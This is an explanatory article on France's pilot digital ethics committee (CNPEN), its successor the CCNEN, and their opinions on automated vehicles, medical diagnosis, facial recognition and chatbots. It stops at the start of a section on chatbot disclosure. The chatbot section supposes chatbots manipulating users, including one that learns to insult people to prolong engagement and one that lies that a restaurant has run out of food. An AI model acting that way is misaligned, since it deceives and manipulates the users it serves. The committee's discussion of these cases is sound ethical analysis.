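# France's pilot committee on digital ethics (CNPEN) and its opinions on artificial intelligence

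## What was the CNPEN, and what became of it?

The Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN, national pilot committee on digital ethics) was a French advisory committee that worked from December 2019 to May 2024. It studied the ethics of digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), and adopted nine numbered, non-binding opinions (*avis*). Their subjects include automated vehicles, chatbots, facial recognition and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). In May 2024 the government replaced the committee with a longer-lived body, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN).

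Both committees grew out of an older one with a similar name, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), which advises on ethics in the life sciences and health. A presidential decree of 23 February 1983 created it, according to *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique* (2002), by the lawyers of the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP). By the end of 2024 it had 45 members and had issued 146 opinions, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2023-2024*.

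### A pilot under the bioethics committee

The push for a digital ethics committee came from computer scientists. In 2010 the national research centre (CNRS) and Inria, the national institute for research in computing, each began a study of the subject. Both studies recommended that computing take a path inspired by the life sciences. From 2012 the two bodies shared a single committee, the CERNA, which was a research-ethics commission inside Allistene, an alliance of French public research organisations. *Pour une éthique du numérique* (Germain, Kirchner and Tessier, 2022), the CNPEN's own book, includes a short history by Max Dauchet, who chaired the CERNA for six years. Dauchet writes that the commission struggled at first to produce opinions, because its subjects were hard to define and had a smaller audience than they do now. He adds that it could not confine its work to researchers,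 because their inventions reached the public almost at once.

In 2018 the idea reached the government through a report on AI by the mathematician Cédric Villani, which gave ethics a large place, and through Opinion 129, in which the CCNE offered to help set up a committee for digital matters. In July 2019 the Prime Minister, Édouard Philippe, asked the CCNE's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, to launch a pilot.

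Philippe's mission letter gave the committee three tasks: to write on the ethical issues of digital science and its uses in every part of society, to help raise awareness and train people in those issues, and to help put in place what it would need to become permanent. The letter also contained three referrals (*saisines*), or formal requests for an opinion, on automated vehicles, chatbots and AI in medical diagnosis.

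The committee first met on 4 December 2019. Its members included computing specialists from universities and companies, philosophers, physicians, lawyers and people from civil society. Some came from the CCNE or the CERNA. The CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2020) names 27 members, while the CCNE's activity report gives 26. A departure may explain the difference, since the director said the membership stayed almost unchanged to the end.

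The director was Claude Kirchner, an emeritus research director at Inria who had coordinated its 2010 study and who chaired the CERNA from 2018 to 2020. His deputy was Catherine Tessier, a research director at the aerospace research office ONERA. Five people sat on both the CNPEN and its parent committee, the CCNE: Kirchner, Gilles Adda, Laure Coulombel, Caroline Martin and Delfraissy, who was president of the CCNE but an ordinary member of the CNPEN.

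### How the committee worked

The CNPEN set out its method in a one-page note. It could receive a referral or choose a subject itself (*autosaisine*, or self-referral). A working group, which outsiders could join, then drafted an opinion under one or more lead members, called rapporteurs. The full committee met every month to debate the drafts.

The opinion on medical diagnosis went through every stage. Prime Minister Philippe made the referral by letter in July 2019, and the committee formed its first working groups in January 2020. By that summer the question had become more precise, and the CNPEN was working on it with the CCNE. Volunteers from both committees, including one rapporteur from each, heard experts and wrote a draft. The committees examined the draft at two plenary meetings and voted on it separately. The opinion is dated 24 November 2022 and is numbered 4 for the CNPEN and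 141 for the CCNE. It was published in 2023.

The committee worked faster on Covid-19, which reached France within months of its first meeting. Two ministers asked for advice on digital tools that might help the country leave lockdown, and the committee answered in May 2020. It also published three shorter "watch bulletins" on its own initiative that spring and summer, one on tracking people and digital solidarity, one on disinformation, and one on telemedicine. Its members acknowledged that ethical reflection needs time, but wrote that the crisis raised questions that could not wait.

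In addition to holding hearings, the committee ran an open call for contributions to its chatbot opinion from July to the end of October 2020. The working group for that opinion built on the CERNA's work up to 2019.

| No. | Date | Subject | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2020 | Digital tools for leaving lockdown | Referral: ministers Olivier Véran and Cédric O |
| 2 | 2021 | Automated vehicles | Referral: Prime Minister |
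| 3 | Late 2021 | Chatbots | Referral: Prime Minister |
| 4 | 24 November 2022 | AI in medical diagnosis (joint with the CCNE) | Referral: Prime Minister |
| 5 | 28 February 2023 | Health data platforms (joint with the CCNE) | Joint work with the CCNE |
| 6 | 26 June 2023 | Retroactive name changes in digital scientific documents | Referral: Inria |
| 7 | 30 June 2023 | Generative AI | Referral: minister Jean-Noël Barrot |
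| 8 | 20 November 2023 | Facial, posture and behaviour recognition | Self-referral |
| 9 | 29 February 2024 | Metaverses (immersive virtual worlds) | None given in the CCNE's summary |

Five of the nine opinions responded to requests from the Prime Minister or a minister, so the government set much of the committee's agenda. But the committee chose on its own initiative to examine recognition technologies, and it published that opinion while France was weighing security measures for the Paris Olympics.

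The CNPEN had few resources, and its members worked unpaid. The CCNE reports that in 2023 and 2024 the pilot committee had two offices in the CCNE's building in Paris, help from the CCNE's administrative staff, and a budget line within the CCNE's allocation. It had one full-time drafter, on a fixed-term contract, from late September 2022, after it had published its first three opinions. The members also worked on English translations of every opinion, because they found that machine translation was much worse for ethics than for technical prose.

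### From pilot to successor

Officials had planned the pilot to last 18 months. Kirchner was to report to Delfraissy in early 2021, and the CCNE would then recommend whether to create a permanent committee and in what form. But the pilot ran for four and a half years. Kirchner later attributed the extension to circumstances, particularly the pandemic, and said the subject required it. In a manifesto printed in their 2022 book, the members said that setting up a full national committee was urgent and that its independence was essential.

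President Emmanuel Macron announced a permanent committee in March 2023, and decree 2024-463 of 23 May 2024 created it. According to *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), a press release issued under the committee's first short name, CCNE du Numérique, it has a president and twenty members, with equal numbers of women and men and three-year terms renewable once. Two members come from France's highest courts, the Conseil d'État and the Cour de cassation, six from scientific research and two from civil society. The other ten are people with a recognised interest in digital ethics, seven of them proposed by government ministers.

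French officials describe this as making the pilot permanent, but the decree sets up the CCNEN for only five years. The press release also presents France as the first nation with a national ethics committee devoted to digital technology. Whether that is true depends on how broadly one defines such a committee, since Germany had a temporary national ethics commission in 2017 that dealt only with automated driving.

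The new committee went a long time without a president or members, and still had neither at the end of 2024. That November, its name nonetheless appeared beside the CCNE's on a Paris conference that former members of the pilot committee helped to organise. At the end of the CCNE's activity report, Delfraissy complained that the new committee's creation had fallen far behind and that getting it started was now "une urgence".

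Macron appointed Kirchner president by a decree of 25 February 2025. Prime Minister François Bayrou named eighteen members in the Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2025), after the two high courts had chosen theirs. By then, more than fifteen months had passed since the founding decree. If the five years run from that decree, a quarter of that time had passed before the CCNEN could hold a full meeting.

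A comparison of the 2025 decree with the 2020 list of members gives six returning names besides Kirchner:

- Raja Chatila, a roboticist
- Éric Germain, a historian and anthropologist of religions
- Alexei Grinbaum, a philosopher and physicist at the atomic energy commission (CEA)
- Catherine Tessier, the former deputy director
- Serena Villata, a computer scientist at the CNRS
- Célia Zolynski, a professor of private law

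All six had been co-rapporteurs of a CNPEN opinion: Chatila and Grinbaum on generative AI, Germain and Tessier on name changes, and Villata and Zolynski on metaverses. Some other rapporteurs are absent, possibly by choice, including Laurence Devillers, who was the third rapporteur on generative AI, and both rapporteurs on facial recognition.

The fourteen newcomers include the machine-learning researcher Francis Bach, the economist Nicolas Curien and Sylvie Joseph, a board member of the postal group La Poste. The CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) lists everyone's profession. Public research and the judiciary dominate, and nobody is listed as an employee of a company that builds large AI models.

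### Two committees, one administration

The CNPEN became a separate institution, though it is commonly believed to have dissolved into the CCNE. The mistake is easy to make because the successor first called itself the "CCNE du Numérique" and publishes on the CCNE's website. But in its press release *Le C.C.N.E. se félicite de la création…* (2024), the CCNE welcomed a "new entity" that it would support and work with. The French public lawyers Debaets, Palma-Amalric and colleagues also treat the pilot as having become a new institution in *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés. Actualités de l’année 2024*.

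The CCNE handles the CCNEN's administration and finances and gives it technical support. The CCNE's president also proposes one of the CCNEN's twenty members, at present the sociologist Emmanuel Didier, who sits on both committees. According to the decree, as quoted by Debaets and colleagues, the two committees may meet as a single body on a subject of common interest if both presidents want it.

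The CCNE and the CCNEN are otherwise separate, each with its own president, members and field. They also have different legal bases. When the Prime Minister named new CCNE members in the Journal officiel's *Décret du 14 mai 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2025), he acted under the public health code and on a report from the health minister. For the CCNEN, he acted under the 2024 decree and on a report from the economy minister.

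No merger had taken place by December 2026. On 4 December, the Élysée's *Proposition de nomination d’Hervé Chneiweiss comme président* (2026) announced that Macron intended to appoint Hervé Chneiweiss as head of the CCNE, once committees of both houses of parliament had given their view. The announcement concerns only the CCNE.

The CCNEN has relied heavily on this partnership in its early work. In a joint declaration of 23 February 2026, *Les jeunes face aux réseaux sociaux numériques*, the CCNE and the CCNEN warned about the effect of social media on young people's mental health. They also warned about generative AI and "AI companions", which in their view rely on the same pursuit of personalisation and engagement. They asked states to require protective default settings for young people and placed the responsibility solely on designers, not on users or parents. Kirchner had named young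 people as the first of the new committee's three priorities, ahead of democracy and the environment.

The first numbered opinion followed on 7 April 2026. The CCNE and the CCNEN's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026) deals with devices that measure or alter nervous system activity, often using AI. It is Opinion 150 of the CCNE and Opinion 10 of the CCNEN, which continues the pilot committee's numbering. The working group dates from June 2024, when the CCNEN had no members. Tessier was one of the two rapporteurs.

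The two committees see real promise for patients with neurological disease or disability. Outside medicine, for instance in devices sold to boost performance or well-being, they find the benefits uncertain and the risks poorly documented. They therefore recommend:

- a ban on invasive devices without a medical reason
- the status of sensitive personal data, under EU data protection law, for recordings of neural activity, with explicit and informed consent for their use
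- measures against discriminatory use of such data, especially at work
- specific protection for children and adolescents, whose nervous systems are still developing

They also want the subject discussed in the public debates before the next revision of France's bioethics law. The opinion could then influence the law, though Parliament is free to ignore it.

### How independent is it?

The CCNEN calls itself independent and says its members, who are volunteers, have no obligations to the institutions that chose them. The government still has considerable influence over its membership. The President of the Republic chooses the committee's president, the Prime Minister appoints most of the members, and ministers propose seven of the twenty. The government had less influence over the pilot committee's membership, since Philippe left it to the CCNE to assemble the members, and Delfraissy did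 so with help from the research community, especially Inria.

The actual appointments are more reassuring than the rules. Five of the seven people ministers proposed were veterans of the pilot, so it is hard to see them as loyalists chosen to tame the committee. A sixth veteran, Villata, came through the national digital council. Ministers do not propose members for thirteen of the seats, although several of the bodies that fill them, such as Inria and the CNRS, are public institutions. The committee can also still choose its own subjects.

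The CCNEN seems to have weaker institutional protection than the CCNE. The CCNE's mission is set by a statute, which only Parliament can change, whereas the CCNEN rests on a decree that a later government could amend or repeal by itself. Even the CCNE is not on the list of independent authorities in a law of January 2017, and Debaets and colleagues class it among bodies that define themselves as independent. The long wait for members in 2024 and 2025 also showed that a government can silence such a committee by not appointing anyone.

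The CCNEN's purpose might also make it difficult for the committee to advise against a technology that the state wants. The CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025) presents the appointment as part of a strategy for French and European sovereignty, and describes ethics as a tool that complements competitiveness. Kirchner has said that ethics helps progress rather than slowing it. The call for a ban in the neurotechnology opinion is some evidence that such a committee can give such advice, but the evidence is limited because it is a single opinion, written jointly with the older and better protected CCNE.

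Kirchner's first term ends in February 2028, and the members' terms end that September. The committee's five years, counted from the decree, end in May 2029, and the government will then have to decide whether France keeps a digital ethics committee.

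## What did it advise on automated vehicles, medical diagnosis and facial recognition?

In each of these opinions, the committee asked what people should still control when a machine does something they used to do for themselves. It gave its most detailed answer on automated vehicles.

The CNPEN unanimously adopted its opinion on automated vehicles, *Le « véhicule autonome »*, on 7 April 2021 and published it on 20 May. Raja Chatila and Catherine Tessier were the rapporteurs. The opinion contains 19 recommendations and lists the thirteen people the working group heard from. They came from vehicle makers, transport operators, the Lyon and Rouen city authorities and the ministry responsible for transport, and none of them represented a union, an insurer or crash victims.

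The usual scale of driving automation comes from the engineering body SAE International. It appears in *Analyse et statistiques. Édition 2025* (2025), a yearbook from the French carmakers' association (CCFA).

| Level | Automation | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Drives |
| 1 | Assisted | Drives, with help on steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial | Watches constantly while the system steers and controls speed |
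| 3 | Conditional | May stop watching, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | High | Nothing, within the conditions the system is built for |
| 5 | Full | Nothing, anywhere |

The committee considered systems that replace the driver in ordinary driving, roughly levels 3 to 5 of automation. Level 3 poses a particular problem because someone who has stopped watching the road may have to start driving again.

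### The word "autonomous"

Roboticists call a machine autonomous if it does its tasks without human help once programmed. Human autonomy means much more, because people set their own goals and choose freely how to act. The CNPEN thought that using the same word for both would make some people fear unpredictable machines and give others the illusion that they could forget about driving and the responsibility that goes with it. It therefore asked public authorities to write "véhicule à conduite automatisée" (automated driving vehicle) in regulations. It likewise objected to the terms "smart" and "augmented" for cameras in its *Projet de position relative aux conditions de déploiement des caméras dites « intelligentes »* (2022).

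The committee also objected to the term "délégation de conduite" (delegated driving), since people normally delegate a decision, and part of the responsibility for it, to another person. French law kept the term, which it had used since 2016, and the highway code's new category is the "véhicule à délégation de conduite" (Berrada, 2021, *Véhicules autonomes, un pas dans la mobilité de demain*). The practical harm is probably small, because the law sets out who is liable regardless of the term.

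### Dilemmas in France and Germany

The CNPEN regarded the question of whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash as a thought experiment about human moral choice that transfers badly to real roads. A real car has uncertain data and very little time. A crash that the committee cites for a different purpose illustrates this. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry because its sensors had not distinguished the white trailer from the pale sky behind it. The software had not detected the obstacle, so it could not have chosen whom to hit.

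The committee added that a car is not a moral agent, since its actions follow algorithms that a designer fixed beforehand. This moves the moral question to the designer without answering it. The committee accepted that someone must still settle which distinctions the software draws between the things it detects, and how it selects an action that will hurt somebody. It listed five options, which authorities and makers could combine:

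- keep automated vehicles out of certain areas
- give them separate lanes
- have the software choose at random
- write explicit rules into legislation, if programmers can implement them
- give dilemmas no special treatment in the control software

It did not choose between them, and none of its 19 recommendations concerns dilemmas.

The German transport ministry's ethics commission was more definite in the twenty rules it published in 2017, which the CNPEN summarises. Under these rules, vehicles should avoid dilemmas as far as possible. Where they can't, they should protect people before animals and property, make no distinction between people, and not sacrifice anyone who has no part in using the vehicles. A regulator applying the rules could reject software that ranks pedestrians by age or swerves onto a pavement to save its passengers, while the French list rules out neither.

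The French committee described the engineering problem well, but the German rules are more useful to a regulator. The committee suggested that a random choice would break the causal chain leading to the harm. This is hard to accept, because a maker who programs a random choice has still decided how to spread the risk, as has a maker whose car simply brakes in its lane.

### A handover seconds before a crash

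Suppose a level 3 car is on a motorway and its occupant is reading. The car approaches a stationary lorry that its driving system cannot handle, and four seconds before impact the system signals the occupant to take over.

The CNPEN wanted makers to plan for such failures. A failing car should be able to continue in a degraded mode, return control to the user, or stop without endangering anyone, and it should report the fault to the user. The committee also wanted regulation to require strict verification of any machine learning used in functions such as braking and obstacle detection. It ruled out systems that keep learning while in use, because their behaviour could become unpredictable.

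Four seconds' notice might technically meet this advice, because returning control to the user is one of the acceptable responses and the committee set no minimum warning time. But the committee also questioned whether a user who is busy with something else can take over. If not, the maker in this example needs a car that can brake or stop safely on its own.

The committee recommended that the state adapt driving-licence training, after studies of the skills people need, what they can realistically do, and how makers should design the cabin and controls. It also wanted users of private vehicles always to be able to choose between manual and automated driving. That could become hard to defend if automated driving proves much safer, since people who chose to drive manually would also put other road users at greater risk.

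Who is responsible after the crash? The government answered the criminal side of this question in an ordinance of 14 April 2021, a week after the committee's vote, and the CNPEN describes it in an annex. The driver is not criminally liable while the system is on and working within its conditions of use. The law presumes that the maker is liable instead, though the maker can rebut the presumption. Liability returns to a driver who:

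- voluntarily takes back control
- has not taken over by the end of the transition period
- disobeys police instructions

If the transition period in the example were ten seconds, the manufacturer would be liable for a crash after four seconds. But if the occupant grabbed the wheel after two seconds and hit a motorcyclist, the occupant could be liable for having taken back control. The rule seems to favour an occupant who does nothing over one who tries to help. Courts may soften this effect, but the committee did not discuss it.

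Compensation follows different rules under the Badinter law of 1985, which lets a crash victim claim from the vehicle's driver or keeper (usually the owner), who must have insurance. The committee expected the owner's insurer to keep paying victims and then to pursue whoever it held responsible, such as the carmaker, an equipment supplier or the software operator. It did not find the law satisfactory for automated driving, and asked whether the maker should be automatically liable whenever the system is on and whether the companies involved should pay into a guarantee fund.

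The ordinance also allowed passenger and goods services with no driver on board, starting no later than September 2022, as long as a person can intervene remotely. The organiser or operator of the service is criminally liable for a crash, while the remote operator is liable for offences they commit by intervening or failing to intervene. The committee recommended that remote operators be able to take control at any time, as far as this is feasible, but its own analysis gives reasons to doubt that they could. One person would watch several vehicles, lose concentration in long quiet periods, and then perhaps face several incidents at once without having followed any of them. Much depends on how many vehicles each operator supervises, and the committee raised that question without proposing a limit.

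### Data, mobility and public choice

Investigators need a record of who was in control at the moment of a crash. Automated cars also collect data on their users, passers-by and nearby homes. The CNPEN feared a drift into general and permanent surveillance. It asked for work on anonymisation, deletion periods and data transfers outside Europe. It also said nobody should lock or move a car against its user's wishes, except at the request of public authorities acting under a precise law.

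A second ordinance of 14 April 2021 gave accident investigators and insurers access to records of when the system was driving. Police, emergency services and road managers gained access to anonymised data for detecting accidents and dangerous conditions. None of them needs the user's consent. In response, the committee mainly asked that sale and rental contracts explain the processing very precisely, which is a mild request given its warning about surveillance.

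The committee was tougher on the claimed benefits of automation. Most planned deployments were in industrialised countries and in settings with few accidents, such as low-speed zones, so their effect on road deaths was unknown. The committee asked manufacturers for realistic simulations and trials on a representative scale. It cited estimates that on-board sensors and computers raise a vehicle's energy consumption by 3 to 20%, while smoother driving, convoys and better-managed junctions save an average of 9%. Automation could therefore increase or reduce energy use overall, even before counting communication networks or cars that might circle empty because parking costs more. The committee wanted an environmental approval process covering both vehicles and infrastructure.

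The committee also noted that a driverless car is of little use to someone who cannot get into it alone, and that remote areas might lack the infrastructure these cars need to work well. It recommended human assistance for people who need it and a national plan to distribute connected infrastructure fairly.

The committee also wanted a public consultation before any area introduced automated public transport or allowed private and shared automated vehicles on its roads. In 2019 surveys presented by the ministry's transport directorate (DGITM, 2021), 54% of respondents were ready to use an autonomous car, but only 38% could imagine handing over the driving completely. The committee did not say whether the result of a consultation would be binding. An area could refuse a shuttle service, but a ban on private automated cars would be much harder to enforce because they regularly cross municipal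 boundaries.

### Driverless services in 2026

In 2021 the committee wrote that automated driving functions were, with very rare exceptions, neither operational nor on sale. That is out of date, at least in the United States. Matagne (2026), an outside contribution that France's state planning body published in May, describes May Mobility competing with Waymo in Atlanta, and Tesla's first vehicles in Phoenix and Austin. In its introduction to the piece, the planning body called for inventing "vite !" (quickly) a French and European model.

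France has done a good deal of testing of automated vehicles. The CCFA reports 2,000 days of trials and 135,000 km for a single project, SAM, but this averages less than 70 km a day, far from the representative scale the committee wanted. The law is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because France has had rules for remotely supervised services since 2022.

### Medical diagnosis

Doctors who use diagnostic software, like drivers of automated vehicles, need to remain able to overrule a machine that is usually right, though they have more time to do so. The CCNE and CNPEN's *Medical Diagnosis and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains 16 recommendations and seven warnings. The two committees describe diagnosis as combining step-by-step reasoning, which software can strengthen, with a "global" judgement that draws on experience, intuition, discussion with colleagues and the particulars of the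 case.

The committees explain how to measure the software's errors. To take an invented example, suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a cancer, and a system finds 9 of them but also flags 50 healthy people. Its accuracy is about 95%, and its recall, the share of real cancers it finds, is 90%. But its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is only 15% (9 of 59). Adjusting it to raise fewer false alarms would tend to make it miss more cancers. According to the CCNE and CNPEN, developers usually set this balance and doctors rarely do. Part of the medical judgement is therefore made before the doctor sees the patient, and the committees asked the industry to make the trade-off fully clear.

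The committees' general recommendation was human control at every stage of care, from ordering a test to interpreting its result. Such control would mean little if doctors lost the ability to disagree with an AI system, so the more useful recommendation is that medical schools and researchers keep teaching and developing diagnostic methods that do not rely on AI. The committees also called for studies of how people and these systems interact, and conceded that human control would not necessarily remove uncertainty. They wanted evidence that a system benefits patients, in addition to the existing check that it is safe to sell.

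Protections for patients are weaker. According to the committees, France's bioethics law of August 2021 covers informing health professionals that an AI system is in use, giving patients access to the data and results, and making sure developers can explain how the system works. The committees added that the consultation report should mention any use of such a system. This lets patients ask questions or seek a second opinion. But a patient who learns about the system from the report does so after it has been used, so the measure does not amount to consent.

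### Facial recognition: case by case, or a ban?

The committee began work on facial recognition in April 2021 and hoped to finish that year, but the work took more than two and a half years. It unanimously adopted its opinion, *Ethical issues of facial, posture and behavioural recognition technologies* (2023), which again made 19 recommendations. The opinion covers three operations. Authentication checks that someone is who they claim to be, for example to unlock a phone. Identification picks a person out of a group. Categorisation sorts people by traits such as age or emotion.

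The committee thought a clear-cut verdict on all of this neither possible nor desirable, and proposed a method for judging each use. Whoever wants to deploy a system should:

- state its purpose and show that it is useful for that purpose
- map the risks to people's rights
- show that the system is proportionate
- test it under a defined protocol with an independent audit
- compare its costs with those of other solutions
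- keep a non-biometric alternative that does not penalise those who choose it

The organisers of the Tokyo Olympics used facial recognition to admit athletes and staff, but the committee doubted that it was more useful than a magnetic card.

The method is sensible for an airport or an employer choosing a system, but it is less convincing as an answer to people who want bans. The CNPEN argued that a general ban or moratorium on research would cause problems because the same research serves other purposes, such as recognising objects. Governments can, however, ban a use without banning research. The committee did not recommend banning even the uses it called "inherently problematic", which included attempts to detect sexual orientation, ethnic origin or political opinion, and emotion recognition in recruitment or legal proceedings.

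Supporters of a ban can also cite the committee's own observation that surveillance changes society little by little, without anyone noticing. Reviewing systems one at a time could miss this, as each may look acceptable alone. Such reviews also depend on operators disclosing what they use. Six days before the committee's vote, the news site Disclose reported that Interior Ministry services had been using BriefCam video analysis software since 2015 and that it had a facial recognition function. The report led the data protection authority, the CNIL, to open an inspection, according to its *Décision n° MED 2024-150* (2024).

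The committee had some public support for avoiding a ban on facial recognition. Its consultation drew 239 contributions, and most respondents opposed a ban or moratorium, even though most did not use the technology or did not want to. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not represent the French public.

EU legislators chose to ban some uses. The prohibitions in the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025 and cover:

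- sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions

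The exceptions allow police to search for certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locate suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must provide for them, and a court or an independent authority must give prior authorisation except in urgent cases. Identification from recorded footage remains legal under stricter rules, and the ban on inferring emotions does not cover court proceedings.

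The uses that the Act permits therefore still need case-by-case judgement, and the committee's method could help with that. But legislators were able to set firm limits on several of the uses that had worried the committee. The committee's opinion came too late to influence those limits, since EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023 and the opinion was published on 29 January 2024, according to the committee's press release, CNPEN (2024).

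## What did it advise on chatbots?

CNPEN's third opinion, *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021), answered Philippe's referral on chatbots. The members present adopted it unanimously on 15 September 2021, and the committee published it on 9 November, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Laurence Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum were the rapporteurs.

The opinion contains 13 recommendations, 10 design principles and 11 research questions. Most of the recommendations ask manufacturers or developers to act, and only four explicitly give public authorities or legislators a task. Yet according to the committee's press release, *Agents conversationnels* (2021), the recommendations were for public authorities and the design principles for industry.

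### The public call and the technology of 2021

CNPEN's 2020 call for contributions, *Les enjeux éthiques des agents conversationnels*, asked about 20 topics, usually with a short scenario. In one, a user asks a chatbot to order a pizza and it proposes a single restaurant, although fifteen nearby could supply the pizza. Respondents had to say whether the chatbot should explain the other choices.

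The committee received 96 contributions, many of them from people with a background in law or computer science. They disagreed sharply:

- Some thought people needed to treat chatbots as partly human in order to talk to them, while others wanted to stop chatbots from saying "I".
- Some saw no more harm in insulting a chatbot than in insulting a refrigerator, while others thought it degraded the person doing it.
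- Some saw chatbots that imitate the dead as a way to "cheat" death, while others saw an attack on human dignity.
- Developers thought some wrong answers were inevitable, while users regarded them as design failures.

Respondents widely agreed on transparency and respect for users' autonomy. The committee accepted that they were not a representative sample, and it discussed their answers in three working sessions without tallying them.

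Most chatbots on the market in 2021 followed dialogue strategies that their developers had written in advance. The committee also considered newer systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA. These are language models, which learn to predict the next words from huge amounts of text and can converse on almost any subject. The committee held its three hearings between February and May 2020, before GPT-3 was available, with a professor of medicine, a sociologist and a company that made recruitment software. It nevertheless recognised language models as a turning point, and said that ethical work on chatbots would have to continue over the next three to five years.

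### Who answers for what a chatbot says?

The committee based its central argument on people's tendency to attribute thoughts, wishes and feelings to whatever speaks to them, whether it is an oracle, a toy or a computer. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966, had this effect even though it mostly rephrased what users had said, in the manner of a psychotherapist. People react this way spontaneously, and may continue to even when they know they are talking to a machine.

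But a chatbot has no lived experience behind its words. In the committee's view, it calculates an answer without understanding it, in pursuit of a goal that its developers chose. It can therefore state a falsehood without intending to deceive anyone. Like the automated car, it is not a moral agent, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies involved:

- the manufacturer, who puts the chatbot on the market
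- the developer, who designs it
- the "trainer", who selects the data and tunes the learning algorithm
- the user, who may share responsibility for malicious or inappropriate use

The division of responsibility depends on the case, but developers and manufacturers always bear some of it. If a health chatbot wrongly told someone that a lump was harmless, the committee would ask what the manufacturer had done to prevent such errors and whether it had anticipated them when it selected the data.

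Researchers still disagree about whether language models understand anything, but the committee's conclusion does not depend on the answer. A company should be responsible for a product it designs and sells even if that product has some understanding. The argument is weaker on how to divide responsibility, because the committee gave no rule for doing so, and a company that faces a claim can always try to blame the user.

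### Status, imitation and manipulation

The committee identified three main tensions: the chatbot's status, its imitation of language and emotion, and the public's limited awareness of what chatbots can do, including their ability to manipulate people.

The committee thought users should never see a chatbot as a responsible person. But it did not want to eliminate human-like chatbots, since people's tendency to see them as human can help a "virtual nurse" get patients to follow medical instructions. It recommended that manufacturers limit how far they personify chatbots (Recommendation 1) and that everyone who talks to a chatbot be clearly told it is a machine (Recommendation 2). The committee found a chatbot's use of "I" troubling, but thought avoiding the word in every context would be just as problematic. As a compromise, it said a chatbot should not use "I" to claim human competence or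 responsibility, as in "I am your doctor".

Imitation becomes more powerful when a chatbot detects and simulates emotions. The committee thought a "sad" chatbot might deepen one person's depression but relieve another's pain. It also warned that artificial empathy could lead to attachment, guilt or misplaced trust. In its design principles, it asked developers to use these techniques only in proportion to the chatbot's purpose, and to explain their limits so that users do not overestimate what they can do.

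The committee noted that developers often judged a chatbot by engagement, meaning users' willingness to keep talking, and could train it to increase that measure. It imagined a chatbot that learns that people tend to respond to insults and starts insulting its user to prolong the conversation.

The committee gave the example of a chatbot that refuses to order fast food for someone who has not exercised enough. It asked whether the chatbot should pretend that the restaurant has run out or explain the medical reasons. The committee considered manipulation morally problematic even when it is useful. Under Recommendation 5, a manufacturer whose chatbot is meant to influence behaviour must tell users and get their consent, which they can withdraw at any time. Under Recommendation 6, manufacturers should prevent malicious manipulation and threats, and let users report unwanted statements.

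Recommendation 5 covers only influence that is part of the chatbot's intended use, which leaves a significant gap. A company that trained a chatbot to keep people talking might change how they live without meaning to, and could then argue that it needed no consent. In its call for contributions, the committee had also asked whether free and informed consent still means anything when a chatbot steers its user, but it did not resolve the question.

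Several other recommendations deal with particular uses:

- Public authorities should assess how talking toys influence children, and regulate them with regard to children's linguistic, emotional and cultural development.
- Manufacturers should design medical chatbots so that patients do not trust them too much or mistake them for a qualified doctor.
- Designers of chatbots that read physiological data, for example from a smartwatch, should study the risk of dependence.
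- Manufacturers of workplace chatbots should plan for audits that help to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

In a design principle on traceability, the committee advised that chatbots should be able to save parts of conversations as evidence. It acknowledged that this conflicts with privacy, particularly when people confide in a chatbot at home, and left open how much should be recorded. It also called for research on chatbots' long-term effects, their energy use, their consequences for pupils, and better ways to test them in use.

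### A deadbot of a dead father

Suppose a woman's father dies and leaves ten years of text messages. A company offers to turn them into a deadbot, a chatbot that writes the way he did.

The first issue is the father's consent. French data protection law lets people leave instructions about their data after they die, though the committee noted that these provisions do not address deadbots. If he left written permission, the company has a reasonable basis for going ahead. If he did not, his heirs could be asked to consent, but the committee considered this problematic because personal data is not transferable under current law. He also cannot withdraw consent once he is dead. So without a specific law, the decision to use the deadbot would be entirely his daughter's. The committee did not consider what should happen if her brother objected, or whether other people whose words appear in the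 messages should have a say.

Recommendation 12 calls for rules on the data, the deadbot's name and vocabulary, how long it operates, and the conditions of its use. The committee described a Japanese robot that wore a mask of the dead person's face and worked for only 49 days, the length of the traditional mourning period. It did not propose a time limit of its own. Recommendation 1, which asks manufacturers to limit personification, is hard to apply to deadbots, since their purpose is to imitate a particular person.

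Suppose the daughter asks whether she should sell the family home, and the deadbot tells her to sell. Unlike the Japanese robot, which could only repeat what the dead person had said, this deadbot has made up its advice. The committee held that the father could have said such words, but that nobody can claim he did. The daughter may know this and still choose to embrace the illusion. If the deadbot then writes something out of character, she may wonder whether it is a mistake or meaningful, which the committee thought could be painful.

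The company would be responsible as developer and manufacturer. But if the daughter chose which messages to include, she would also be a "trainer" under the committee's definition and might share responsibility for words that hurt her. That would be harsh on a grieving customer, and a specific law could rule it out.

The committee wanted developers to protect users' mental health, and it was particularly concerned about mourning. It had little evidence about the effects and relied mainly on press reports, including one about a young Canadian who used GPT-3 to imitate his dead girlfriend and felt that the chatbot perceived emotions. If a daughter used a chatbot that imitated her dead father, a time limit might prevent lasting dependence, but it could also make her feel that she was losing him again.

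Under Recommendation 11, legislators should regulate deadbots only after an extensive ethical debate across society, which could lead to a ban or a set of rules. Waiting is understandable, because cultures differ widely in how they treat the dead, but until then only general laws would protect the daughter.

### The duty to disclose a chatbot

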